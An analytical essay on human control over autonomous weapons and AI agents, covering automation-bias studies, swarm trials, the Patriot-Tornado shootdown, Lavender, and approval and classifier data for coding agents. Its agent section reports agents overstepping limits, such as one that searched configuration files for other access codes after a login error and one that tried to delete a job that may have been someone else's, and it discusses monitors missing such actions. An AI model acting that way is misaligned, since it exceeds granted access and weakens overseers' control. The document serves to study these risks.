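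Feeling responsible does not always protect people from automation bias. Horowitz and Kahn cite a 2022 study by Chong and colleagues in which people often blamed themselves for a poor AI's failures, lost confidence in themselves and kept relying on it. A unit that reprimands the operator for every machine error could have the same effect.

All of these findings concern one person with one machine or adviser. The triage software can handle larger teams, but both TNO studies paired each participant with a single agent. The findings therefore don't show how responsible the commander and the medic would feel for a drone they share. Each might feel fully responsible, or each might assume that the other was watching. Researchers could test this by giving two people the same veto power, letting the agent make a mistake, and asking each person separately whose job it was to stop it.

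### Planting errors

The most direct test of actual control is to plant errors and count how many the operators catch. The approval rate alone is not enough. Suppose software recommends 100 strikes, ten of which the experimenters have deliberately made wrong. One operator rejects exactly those ten. Another can't tell good recommendations from bad and rejects ten at random. Both approve 90% of the strikes, but the second catches only one of the ten errors on average.

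Experimenters therefore need to count both the wrong recommendations that people reject and the right ones that they accept. Chanda and colleagues report both rates, though they used the model's own mistakes rather than planted ones. The table shows how the main studies measured control.

| Study | Felt control or responsibility | Actual control |
|---|---|---|
| Van der Waa and colleagues | Ratings and interviews | No separate test |
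| Van den Bosch and colleagues | Ratings, and contentment with four replayed decisions | Guidelines followed and patients surviving |
| *How different delegation forms can preserve control in Human Machine Teams* | Experienced control and attributed responsibility | Performance with a deliberately impaired machine |
| Horowitz and Kahn | Trust in AI, but not control | Planted wrong advice, though the main figure counts every switch |
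| Kahn and colleagues | No measure of control | The same planted advice |
| Chanda and colleagues | No measure of control | The model's own errors |

None of these studies combines participants' ratings of how much control they felt with a count of the planted errors they caught. Doing so could identify people who feel in charge but miss most of the errors.

Planted errors have to be rare to be realistic. As in the simulated battlefield task, people make more automation-bias errors when a machine is consistently accurate, according to a review that Kahn and colleagues cite. A test in which much of the advice is wrong may therefore make people look more vigilant than they would be at work. But rare errors make experiments long. If one recommendation in a thousand is wrong, showing a person 20 errors means showing them 20,000 recommendations, which takes almost 28 hours at five seconds each.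 Organisations could spread such a test over months of ordinary work by slipping in fake cases, as long as nobody could act on one by mistake.

Control requires correcting errors as well as catching them. A participant in the autonomous triage design could spot a bad decision without correcting it, so experimenters should check whether an objection changes the outcome. To test control exercised in advance, they could change the instructions a person gives the machine and see whether its behaviour changes as the person intended.

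Experiments on teams with several delegators also need planted errors that arise only from the combination of orders. In the hospital truck case, the list of vehicles and the search area each looked harmless to the person who wrote it. An experimenter could give three people such a mission, vary whether they see one another's orders, and count how often anyone notices the truck before the machine detects it.

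## Field trials and combat

Laboratory experiments leave out high winds, failing radios and operators at the end of a 13-hour day. Field exercises include these problems, and combat adds an enemy and real victims. In both settings, meaningful human control depends on whether people have enough information, time and authority to change what a machine does. It also depends on whether an investigator can later trace the outcome to the people whose decisions led to it.

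### One commander and a hundred robots

The US defence research agency DARPA tested swarms of drones and ground robots in mock towns in its OFFSET programme. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, measured the workload of two swarm commanders at the final exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021. They conclude without qualification that one person can supervise a swarm of 100 robots of different types.

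The commander on duty worked indoors, wearing a virtual-reality headset that showed a model of the town. Outside, the vehicles searched for printed tags that represented clues, civilians, enemies and bombs. The commander started each phase of a mission plan the team had written beforehand, and could add "tactics", such as surveying a particular building. Software chose nearby vehicles with the right equipment, and the vehicles planned their own routes. In an account by Oregon State University, Adams compares the commander to a quarterback who selects a play and makes minor adjustments.

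The figure of 100 robots is the number of different vehicles a commander used in a shift, and fewer were active at any one time. On 16 November, the team put 91 real vehicles in the launch area. The commander sent out 74 of them in the first 35 minutes, many more than once, because the drones' batteries lasted only 10 to 20 minutes. The total passed 100 later in the shift, after the team added 30 simulated vehicles. Another team in the programme used the same exercise to test whether one operator could command more than 150 vehicles. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes that team's system.

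Adams and colleagues estimated workload every five seconds from measurements such as heart rate, breathing, posture and speech. A score of 60 or more out of 100 counted as overload. Of 12,181 estimates, 377 (about 3%) reached that level, but the rate varied widely between shifts.

| Shift | Vehicles available | Estimates showing overload |
|---|---|---|
| 11 November, 15:00, in a hotel because of rain | 26 simulated | 9.5% |
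| 16 November, with important visitors watching | 91 real, then 30 simulated as well | 7.7% |
| 17 November, midday, with high winds and network failures | At most 125 simulated, later 81 real and 30 simulated | 6.1% |
| 18 November, afternoon, with two commanders | 140 real and 50 simulated | None, for the one commander measured |

The shift with the fewest vehicles in the table had the highest rate of overload, so overload did not simply rise with the number of vehicles. On 16 November, overload was more than three times as frequent while the visitors were watching as afterwards. The longest unbroken spell, just over four minutes, came on 17 November while the team was restarting a faulty network. Fan-out estimates, which count machines, would not account for any of these causes.

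The commanders found the work hardest when they could not rely on the software to choose vehicles. At one point the software was ready to assign real and simulated drones to the same task. Launching a real one by mistake could have endangered people in the field, so the commander had to pick out the simulated drones one by one. Both commanders had authority to override the software, but doing so took so much attention that they could do little else.

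The information failures were more serious. During one network problem, the positions on the display were at least half a minute out of date, but the team kept giving orders. "We were flying blind," one commander said. Orders to stop or return also depended on the radio link, so losing it could leave the commander unable to track or recall a vehicle.

The average of 3% is less certain than it looks. The headset had no eye tracker, so the researchers estimated visual workload with a model of someone supervising a single uncrewed aircraft, although the commanders relied heavily on what they saw. Both commanders had also helped to develop the system and had worked on the project for four years. Colleagues watched for safety hazards and changed batteries, and one told the commander which plans and tactics to use.

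The exercise also spared the commander the hardest judgement in war, telling civilians from enemies, because software looked up each tag's number in a table that listed which it represented. Adams and colleagues expect workload to rise if a system has to recognise real objects and may be wrong. The trial is therefore good evidence that a trained person can keep a large swarm working in difficult conditions, but it provides little evidence about whether that person could lawfully decide whom to attack.

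### Two commanders and one swarm

On the last afternoon, the two commanders directed the swarm together, which the designers had not planned for. The commanders divided their part of the town into east and west. They could talk to each other, but neither could see an order the other was preparing until the software had issued it.

One commander said that sharing the swarm lowered the workload because a trusted colleague was looking after the other side. The other commander found the work harder, because it meant announcing any action that might conflict with the colleague's and working out which of them had caused events near the boundary. In the final minutes, both sent vehicles to the east side and coordinated by voice.

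The system's log did not record which of the two commanders had issued each order. The researchers could not reconstruct this afterwards, even though the commanders had been in the same room and nobody had anything to hide. A single additional log entry would have made the orders traceable. It would be easy to add, but designers will think of it only if they expect more than one person to delegate tasks.

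The other team had 181 vehicles in the town that afternoon. DARPA gave each team its own half of the town, and one commander recalled that their team "largely ignored" the other. Dividing the ground this way is a form of exclusive ownership. It avoids most of the problems of distributed delegation as long as the task stays on one side of the line, but a casualty, an enemy truck or a scout drone may cross it.

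### How armies already distribute control

*Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (Ekelhof, 2018) examines how people share control over attacks. Ekelhof took part in courses, observed exercises and talked to more than fifty military practitioners. NATO's targeting process has six phases, which can overlap or repeat.

| Phase | What people decide |
|---|---|
| 1. Objectives | The commander turns political guidance into military aims and limits |
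| 2. Target development | Intelligence staff analyse and check possible targets, and the commander approves a list after hearing from legal and other advisers |
| 3. Capabilities | Specialists match weapons to targets and estimate the harm to civilians |
| 4. Assignment | The commander gives final approval and assigns each target to a force |
| 5. Execution | That force plans the details, confirms the target and attacks |
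| 6. Assessment | Staff examine the effects and whether the attack was lawful |

The debate on autonomous weapons mostly concerns the fifth phase. Ekelhof's 2018 blog post for the ICRC, *Autonomous weapons*, follows an F-16 pilot through that phase on a cloudy night with heavy rain. The mission is to bomb a military compound with satellite-guided weapons. The pilot receives a description of the target, its coordinates and an estimate of the harm to civilians. The coordinates go into the aircraft's computer, which suggests when to release the bombs. The pilot presses the switch, probably without ever seeing the compound, and never gathers intelligence or carries out a legal analysis.

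Roff and Moyes argue that a person who presses a button when a computer indicates, without awareness of the situation, does not have meaningful control. By that standard, this pilot may lack it. Yet the F-16 is not generally considered an autonomous weapon, so the case can support arguments both for and against the pilot having meaningful control.

One conclusion is that distributed control can be lawful. When a pilot is sent to bomb a compound, intelligence staff have checked the target, lawyers have reviewed it and a commander has approved it. The pilot has good reason to rely on them, just as they rely on the pilot to bomb the right coordinates. Several people have had a chance to catch a mistake, and most had more time than the pilot. If this arrangement provides enough human control over a crewed aircraft, having a machine carry out the last step need not remove that control.

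The other conclusion is that everyone can do their part properly without anyone having meaningful control. The pilot trusts the commander, who trusts the lawyers, who trust the intelligence. Ekelhof points out that each decision limits later ones. If an analyst has mistaken a hospital for a barracks, a lawyer who reads only the analyst's file will conclude that the target is lawful. On this reading, current practice is a poor standard for autonomous weapons because it may already lack meaningful human control.

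The second phase separates the two in practice. NATO commanders approve targets at a board where legal advisers, operations staff and representatives of the different forces meet, so at least one person can examine the separate contributions together. Nobody had that opportunity when the combined order for the hospital truck went out. Distributed control is convincing if the board has time for each target and access to the evidence, but much weaker if the board only confirms a long list.

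Analysing a complex group of targets can take months, but armed forces often have less time. NATO members ran out of prepared targets within days or weeks in the Balkans in the late 1990s and in Libya in 2011. A US intelligence specialist told Ekelhof that intelligence staff do 85% to 90% of targeting work. Armed forces therefore have a strong incentive to automate this work first. Even software that is not a weapon can influence who is put on a target list if it decides which pictures an analyst sees or labels a person in them as a fighter.

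CNA (2018), a US organisation that analyses military operations, reached a compatible conclusion from recent wars. It found that control over the trigger pull alone would not protect civilians adequately, and recommended safeguards throughout targeting, policy and testing. This finding supports adding controls earlier in the process, but does not show that control over the trigger pull is unnecessary.

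### The Patriot battery in 2003

A missile crew that believes it is under attack has no time to work through six phases and can only apply decisions that other people made earlier. On 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a US Army Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing the pilot and navigator instantly.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British inquiry, shows how many people had delegated part of the decision to fire. The Patriot's programmers had given its computer very broad criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar, because they had based the criteria on missiles from all over the world and not on the ones Iraq had. When the Tornado began its descent, its flight path fitted these criteria. Senior officers had issued rules that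 let the battery fire in self-defence. Trainers had taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Planners had written the procedure for returning aircraft without considering where the batteries were.

The crew saw a symbol for a missile coming straight at them. The system sent the Tornado an electronic challenge that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but received no reply. The aircraft's transponder had a fault, most likely in its power supply, and the cockpit gave no warning of it. A second, unencrypted identification code might have helped, but the missile battery had not loaded the codes for it.

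The crew had about one minute to decide. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. They also lacked much of the information other units had, because their communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States. They could reach their headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry thought a wider picture of the airspace would have made them more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft.

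A person had to decide to fire and had the authority to refuse, but the information available was very poor. A minute might have been enough for a crew with a working data link and training in false alarms, but this crew's training had in effect taught them automation bias, which made them less likely to wait.

Traceability was unusually good. Investigators had the aircraft's data recorder, the wreckage and statements from both countries, and could connect the missile launch to decisions about software, training, equipment and flight routes. Despite this, nobody was held responsible through charges or discipline. US Central Command found that the crew had followed the rules and had not been negligent, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

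The two countries also emphasised different causes. The American summary attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder, while the British inquiry listed the transponder as one of several contributory factors, most of which concerned the Patriot unit or the organisation around it. If the criteria and training also mattered, repairing transponders would not be enough, because an aircraft with a different fault could be shot down in the same way.

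Every group had followed its instructions, as in the invented case of the unwatched road. The Tornado's crew flew the published route and the Patriot's crew followed the rules of engagement, but the people who wrote those instructions had not checked them against each other. One of the British recommendations was to check every aircraft's transponder by radio after take-off. With that check, both crews would have known about the Tornado's faulty transponder before the Patriot's crew had to decide whether to fire.

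A Patriot missile also killed Nathan White, a US Navy pilot who was returning to the carrier *Kitty Hawk* (The Register, 2004). Ekelhof counts the US Army and Navy investigations of the shoot-down among the earlier inquiries that are still relevant to autonomous technology.

### Lavender in Gaza

The Patriot inquiries had access to the people and equipment involved, but outsiders have had no such access to Israel's targeting software. It is therefore important to separate what the Israeli military has acknowledged from what others allege.

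The military acknowledges having a tool called Lavender. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) quotes a reply in which the military described the tool as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence about members of armed groups, and said it was not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. According to an article in the AI Incident Database, the military also acknowledged in November 2023 that it used "automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace".

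The allegations come from +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham based on the accounts of unnamed intelligence officers. Fortune (2024) summarises these accounts but says it could not verify them. The officers said that Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how closely they resembled known militants, and that as many as 37,000 people were on its list at one point. The data behind it reportedly included some civil defence workers, so people doing similar work might have scored highly.

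The officers said the army knew the system was only 90% accurate. One of them, quoted in Longreads' *Lavender* (2024), typically spent "20 seconds" on a target before authorising a bombing, mainly to confirm that the target was male. The officers said that early in the war, nobody required them to check why the machine had chosen someone or to look at the raw intelligence.

If these accounts are accurate, the check could hardly work. A list of 37,000 people would contain 3,700 mistakes if 90% accuracy means that one in ten did not belong there. Confirming that a target is male would exclude women, but it would not distinguish a male civil defence worker from a fighter.

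At 20 seconds per name, one officer could approve the whole list in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour days. Twenty officers who divided the list and spent ten minutes on each name would need about 39 such days. Ten minutes may still be too little to establish that someone is a fighter, and estimating the harm to neighbours and family takes longer. But the calculation suggests that the shortage of time would have resulted largely from decisions about staffing and speed, whereas more staff would not have given the Patriot crew another minute.

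In a statement reported by The Washington Times (2024), the military denied using AI to identify militants or to predict who might be one. It said that information systems are tools for analysts, who must independently verify that each target is acceptable under international law and the military's own restrictions.

The statement and the allegations contradict each other on whether the software rated people. Their accounts of human review could both be true, because the military describes what its rules require and the officers describe what they say they did. A rule that analysts must verify targets does not show whether an analyst spent 20 seconds or two days on a target.

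A person had to approve each strike, so the officers had formal authority, but by their account they lacked the information and time to exercise it properly. Approvals may have left records with officers' names on them, but such records would show who approved a strike, not who set the threshold score or chose the data. An inquiry that relied on these records alone could make the officers a moral crumple zone, blaming them for failures of a system they had little control over.

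The defence think tank RUSI, in *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, judges that the evidence suggests the military used AI more for speed than for accuracy. It also cautions that nobody can fully assess the reported claims unless the military gives access to its systems. The military's denials can't be fully assessed without that access either.

### The strikes on Iran

The United States and Israel began striking Iran on 28 February 2026. The press reported at the time that US forces were using Claude to help assess intelligence and identify targets, and Varella also writes that the military was still using the model in March.

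Even if the press reports are right that a model took part, judging who had control requires knowing how it was used. A model that summarises a long report for an analyst, who then reads the important passages, may improve the analyst's information. But if a model ranks hundreds of sites for a commander who has time to look at only the first few lines of each entry, the ranking could settle most of the decision before any person sees it, even if an officer approves every strike.

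To judge the four conditions, an investigator would need to know which phases of targeting used the model, how long people spent checking its output and how often they rejected it. The investigator would also need the model's instructions and inputs. A mistake in a strike could come from the model, but also from an old map or a wrong database entry that people would have used without the model. It would be hasty to assume either that the AI caused every error in such a campaign or that human approval prevented any errors.

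### Drones in Ukraine

In Ukraine, radio jamming has encouraged designers to automate the last part of a drone attack. With terminal guidance, a pilot finds a target on the video feed and locks the software onto it. The drone then steers itself towards the target, even if jamming cuts its link to the pilot.

The pilot has information and authority up to the moment of lock-on, and may lose both together soon afterwards. If the pilot locks on from 500 metres and the drone flies at 100 kilometres an hour, it arrives 18 seconds later. If the link fails in that time, the pilot can't respond to a soldier who raises his hands or an ambulance that stops beside the target vehicle. This gap is short compared with the two hours a Harpy munition may search, and people have long accepted similar gaps with guided missiles. It grows if pilots lock on from further away.

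Some drones trail a thin optical fibre that carries video to the operator and commands to the drone, so the operator can keep control when radio is jammed. The fibre limits where the drone can fly and may break.

With terminal guidance, the pilot still chooses the particular target. The software makes that choice if it is allowed to search for any vehicle of a listed type, or to pick a new target when it loses the first. On the Geneva chair's reading of the September 2026 text, a drone given only a class of targets would fit the description of an autonomous weapon. A software change could move the same drone into or out of that category, and an observer on the ground could not see the change.

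Ukrainian forces have also used drones in groups. According to press accounts from 2025 of software by the Ukrainian company Swarmer, people designate the target and delegate the attack to a few drones, which decide among themselves when each should strike. One drone might observe while others carry bombs.

The people can still understand the whole order when it involves three drones and one target. Their control weakens if the group covers a larger area, takes requests from several units or continues after losing contact. Tracing a decision then depends on records that survive the attack. If the drone that made the decision has blown itself up, other drones or a ground station would need to have kept a copy of each exchange. Both sides change their equipment quickly, so accounts from 2025 may understate the autonomy of drones in late 2026.

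### Which cases become public

Combat provides the most relevant evidence about control, but incidents are documented very unevenly. The Tornado's loss led to an inquiry because an ally had killed the two people aboard. If another air-defence crew had waited 30 seconds and seen the system reclassify a "missile" as an aircraft, there might have been no report. The inquiry therefore explains how control can fail, but not how often crews correctly overrule the system.

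Successful demonstrations have the opposite bias, toward good results, because teams choose when to show a swarm to visitors and companies that sell drone software have good reason to describe the missions that worked. OFFSET is more useful than most demonstrations because Adams and colleagues also published the crashes, the network failures and the gaps in their data.

Anonymous sources can reveal practices that official statements omit, and officers who describe secret operations may be unable to give their names safely. But readers can't tell how typical these officers' experience was, or whether they saw the whole process. Official sources have their own interest in the outcome. Even Ekelhof's study, which the Dutch defence and foreign ministries commissioned, went to the defence ministry for clearance before publication. It describes doctrine and practitioners' accounts of it, but does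 not measure how carefully they reviewed targets in a particular war.

Armed forces could release some of the missing evidence without revealing targets. They could publish how many seconds reviewers spent on each recommendation, how many recommendations they rejected, and how many approved targets later turned out to be wrong. The software's logs should already contain the first two numbers, if its designers chose to record them.

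## AI agents in everyday use

Companies that sell AI agents have begun to publish some of the figures that armed forces do not release, such as how often people reject what a machine proposes. An AI agent combines a language model with tools to carry out multi-step tasks, and its software can log each command and human reply. Most of the published figures concern Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software. According to Anthropic, its users average 20 hours a week with it, so its logs contain far more human decisions than any field trial.

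### Teams of a thousand agents and more

Some of the largest teams have worked on mathematics. Live Science reported in *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (September 2026) that about 10,000 OpenAI agents took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A computer checked the proof, so nobody had to follow the agents' steps to know it was correct. The origin of the idea was harder to establish. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of Buckmaster's unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen.

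*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026), published by Anthropic, describes two projects to write a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. In the first, one researcher directed dozens of agents for 11 days. Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped collaborating effectively. The remedy was a platform with a shared graph that linked each statement to the smaller statements needed to prove it and showed which statements were ready to work on.

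The agents proved 29,500 intermediate theorems, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026). That is almost two a minute, day and night. At that rate, the researcher could direct the work but could not have reviewed every step, so the proof-checking software did the reviewing.

In the second project, 1,000 agents reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours with no researcher steering them. People made their decisions beforehand:

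- They listed 60 statements to prove and supplied definitions, a one-sentence sketch of the route and 47 smaller results from the first project.
- They made one agent the lead and the other 999 its helpers.
- They put every agent in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, with no internet access.
- They had software check every command and file edit before it ran, and had a separate monitor review the team's actions.

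The agents worked out the rest, using a shared database to claim tasks and exchange notes. The lead received 19 automatic reminders of the time left, each with encouragement to keep going.

This arrangement resembles that of the commander who sets limits in the evening, but on a much larger scale. It worked under unusually good conditions. The goal was exact, a program could check whether the agents had reached it, and a failed attempt wasted only time and computing power. The team also had a strict hierarchy. According to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents cooperate efficiently when one can treat another as a tool with defined inputs and outputs, but have trouble when they must deal with each other as long-lived peers with no clear order of rank. Distributed delegation often requires agents to work as peers in this way.

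### What people approve

Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked its user for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. The table gives the main published figures on how people used that control. A turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

| Measure | Result | Published in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Permission requests that users approve | 93%, later 97% | March and August |
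| Proposed plans that users reject | 39% | August |
| Interactive sessions that start with permission requests switched off | 25% | August |
| Sessions in which the user approves everything automatically | About 20% for newer users, over 40% for experienced ones | February |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% for new users, about 9% for experienced ones | February |

Most requests are probably harmless, so these approval rates don't show how carefully people review them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test in which a research company hired 1,053 professional testers. The testers knew they were in a coding study, but not which behaviour it would measure. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. They gave the same commands to a classifier, a model that labels actions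 as safe or dangerous.

| | Classifier blocked the command | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked the command | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89%. Requiring both to approve each command would have raised the number caught only from the classifier's 937 to 943. The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

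The testers had no files of their own to lose, so people guarding their own work might do better. The post also doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers rejected. Anthropic sells the product and benefits when agents run longer without pausing. Even with these reservations, a catch rate of one in seven is too low for approval prompts to serve as a main safeguard.

Anthropic used the result to justify "auto mode", in which the classifier replaces most permission requests. Auto mode became the default for individual and small-team subscriptions in August. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to proceed or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user has to approve actions by hand again.

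The company also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, and people doing riskier work may have preferred to approve actions themselves.

The classifier also makes mistakes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March, describes a test on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. The classifier missed 17% of them, or about nine. In most of the misses that the engineers examined, it had identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented. For example, a user who says "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't clearly agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.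 Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

The 39% rejection rate for plans suggests that reviewing plans is a better use of human attention than reviewing single commands. A plan shows the user what the agent is about to do and why, while it is still easy to change. A single command may be hard to judge without that context. The rejection rate does show that people are exercising choice, but it does not measure how many errors they catch, since some users probably reject a plan only because they prefer another approach.

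### From permission to monitoring

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt more often, which suggests that they are exercising control differently rather than giving it up. On this view, people need to be in a position to step in when it matters, and requiring them to approve every action would add friction without necessarily adding safety.

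The interruption rate is limited evidence of how closely users watch the agent. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand had grown to more than 45 minutes by January 2026. If experienced users let the agent work longer, they have more time to interrupt each turn, so the rate per turn can rise even if they watch no more closely. The study acknowledges that they may also take on harder tasks.

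Many interruptions have little to do with oversight. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of cases). Another 17% of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. If the 32% figure also holds for experienced users, they interrupt to supply context or a correction in about three turns out of a hundred.

People also have more and more agent work to monitor. *At Anthropic, AI agents wait on people 80% of the time* (Fortin, 2026) summarises the company's study of its own staff. By August, their agents were working six hours for every hour of human work. Reading everything the agents wrote would have taken even non-technical employees more than half their working week. Yet in interactive sessions, the agent spent about 80% of the time waiting for a person to answer. The backlog of unread work is a reason for agents to ask more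 questions, but an employer who looks only at the waiting time will want them to ask fewer.

Agents can reduce the burden on the people supervising them by asking when they need clarification. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. This resembles Miller's requirement that machines report when they can't do what the supervisor asked. Within Anthropic, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. But users who rely on the agent's questions learn only about the problems it has recognised.

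A monitor could instead read the reasoning an agent writes while it works through a problem. The UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that this reasoning is becoming a less complete guide to what models do.

Even people who follow the work closely may leave the important choices to the agent. In Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts carried out a realistic statistical analysis with Claude Code. The experimenters chose at random which option the agent would favour, and the analysts went with that option 86% of the time, so the merits of the options can't explain the agreement. The analysts weren't necessarily wrong, because such decisions often have more than one reasonable answer. But their own experience and values were supposed to settle the choice.

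Monitoring can therefore be real control only if people look at the right things, form their own view and can still change the result. The logs record whether a user interrupted a turn, but not whether a user who didn't interrupt was watching carefully.

### Agents with several users

Most of these figures describe one person directing one agent, but companies are now putting agents into shared workspaces, where a whole team can give them work. Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* compares this change to moving from a single-player to a multiplayer game.

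When people share computers, it is harder to tell what an agent may do. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user said "cancel my job", meaning a program running on shared computers. The agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although it could have belonged to someone else. Claude Code's classifier now has a rule against changing jobs that the agent did not create. This protects other users without requiring the classifier to decide which user has more authority.

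Language models have difficulty following an order of rank. *Control Illusion* (Geng and colleagues, 2025) tested six models with pairs of simple conflicting instructions, for instance about the format of an answer, with one instruction in each pair marked as having priority. The models did not reliably follow that instruction, and appeals to authority, expertise or majority opinion influenced them more than the formal ranking did. A shared agent with this weakness might obey a junior employee who writes like a director. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* similarly found that assertive wording can prevail. Newer models may do better, but an organisation that needs a firm order of rank has good reason to enforce it outside the model, through permissions.

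Ranking people is not always the right way to resolve their disagreements. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* that users may legitimately rank their values differently. If an agent merges their positions into one recommendation, the result can hide whose priorities prevailed. They want agents to keep such disagreements visible and let users challenge the premises behind a recommendation. In an office, an agent might report that sales wants Tuesday and support wants Thursday, and leave the choice to a manager.

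### A chain of three agents

A hypothetical case illustrates what the proposed remedies can do. A finance director tells a planning agent to cut the cost of file storage by Friday without deleting anything the lawyers have to keep. The planning agent asks a storage agent to get rid of files that nobody has opened for two years, but doesn't pass on the restriction. The storage agent sends a list of these files to a clean-up agent, which deletes them. They could easily include old evidence for a lawsuit, since people rarely open such files. The company's lawyer doesn't know about the job.

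*Checking each handoff.* Anthropic's engineers found that an agent receiving a task treats the sending agent's instruction as if it came from the user, so the task looks fully authorised. Claude Code therefore runs its classifier when one agent delegates to another and again when the results come back. In the storage case, the first check could detect the missing restriction by comparing the planning agent's request with the director's words. If it doesn't, the next check may be based only on the planning agent's words. The return check happens after the deletion and only issues a warning.

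*Intelligent AI Delegation*, by Tomašev and colleagues, proposes a framework with the central rule that agents should delegate only what someone can verify. An agent should keep dividing a task until each part has a result that somebody can check. Each agent also answers for the work of the agent it delegates to, so the storage agent verifies the clean-up agent's work and the planning agent confirms that the storage agent did so. In this case, every check could pass and the evidence would still be gone, because the clean-up agent deleted exactly the files on its list. The checks would protect the evidence only if the contract for each part still contained the director's restriction.

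As another safeguard for long chains, the framework requires an agent at fixed points either to accept liability for everything that happens further down or to stop and get fresh authority from a person. Software can't pay damages, so the first option requires a company to take on the agent's liability. The second would bring the deletion back to the director, but its value depends on how the question is worded. The director would probably treat a list of 40,000 file names the same way as a permission request. "This will delete 600 files from the legal archive" would give the director something specific to reject, but an agent would have to count those files first.

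In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), South and colleagues propose extending the systems that websites already use for logging in. One digital credential identifies the person, another identifies the agent, and a third records that the person has authorized the agent to act, for which purposes, and until when. A service can check these before it carries out a request. Tomašev and colleagues propose similar permissions that an agent can narrow before passing them on but can never widen.

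This would supply the missing restriction. If the director's credential did not cover the legal archive, no agent down the chain could delete anything there, whatever its instructions were. If the credential expired on Friday evening, an agent could not still be deleting files the following week. The record would also show whose authority the clean-up agent had used, which the DARPA swarm's log could not show for its two commanders.

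A credential can only enforce limits that somebody has translated into permissions. It is easy to restrict access to "the legal archive" if that is a folder, but protecting "anything we might need in court" requires a judgement about each file. If the lawyer's evidence is scattered through the sales department's folders, the director's credential may allow an agent to delete all of it. A credential also proves only that the director authorised an action, not that the director understood it. Two people can also hold valid credentials for incompatible purposes.

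*A named owner with a right to stop.* *HAIF* (Bara, 2026) proposes a framework for teams of people and AI, which nobody has yet tested in the field. It starts from the principle that every AI output has a named human owner. Without one, Bara argues, people reviewing a failure can't establish who was responsible, and teams learn to avoid blame instead of learning from the mistake. Mirsky and colleagues also observe that connecting agents to each other does not settle who is responsible for each part of a task.

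The director is the obvious owner of the storage job, but the lawyer has the most to lose, so the archive also needs an owner with the right to stop any job that touches it. A deletion that takes forty seconds leaves little time to use that right, but keeping deleted files recoverable for 30 days would give the lawyer time to act. The order to stop must also reach the clean-up agent, which may keep running after someone switches off the planning agent. Revoking the credential at the storage service is more reliable because every agent in the chain depends on it.

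*Models that accept being stopped.* Credentials and owners control an agent less effectively if it looks for ways around them. In another case in Anthropic's log, an agent hit a login error partway through a task and, without asking for permission, began searching settings and configuration files for other access codes, which might have been meant for a different task. Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct addresses this kind of behaviour by ranking human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026). Under the draft, models must accept shutdown and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and planned for a revised version to guide development from 2027.

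Under such a code, a clean-up agent that could not open the legal archive would report failure and leave the archive alone. The code would not help if the agent had access to the archive, since it would then be breaking no rule. A duty to accept shutdown also leaves the company to decide who may order one. If the lawyer stops the job and the director restarts it, an obedient agent will follow each order in turn.

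For this company, a narrow credential, a 30-day recovery period and an owner for the archive would prevent or repair most of the damage. None of these takes much money or effort, or requires a person to approve files one by one. Much of the benefit comes from the recovery period, because it lets people correct a mistake that every other safeguard missed.

### What the logs can tell us about weapons

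The planted-command result is the finding most relevant to weapons. People who had answered dozens of routine requests almost stopped noticing a dangerous one, and an operator who approves strikes all day has a similar routine. Soldiers have training and a much stronger motive to pay attention, so they might catch more than 5% or 14% of bad recommendations. Anthropic's test with a thousand people shows that armed forces could measure how many their operators catch.

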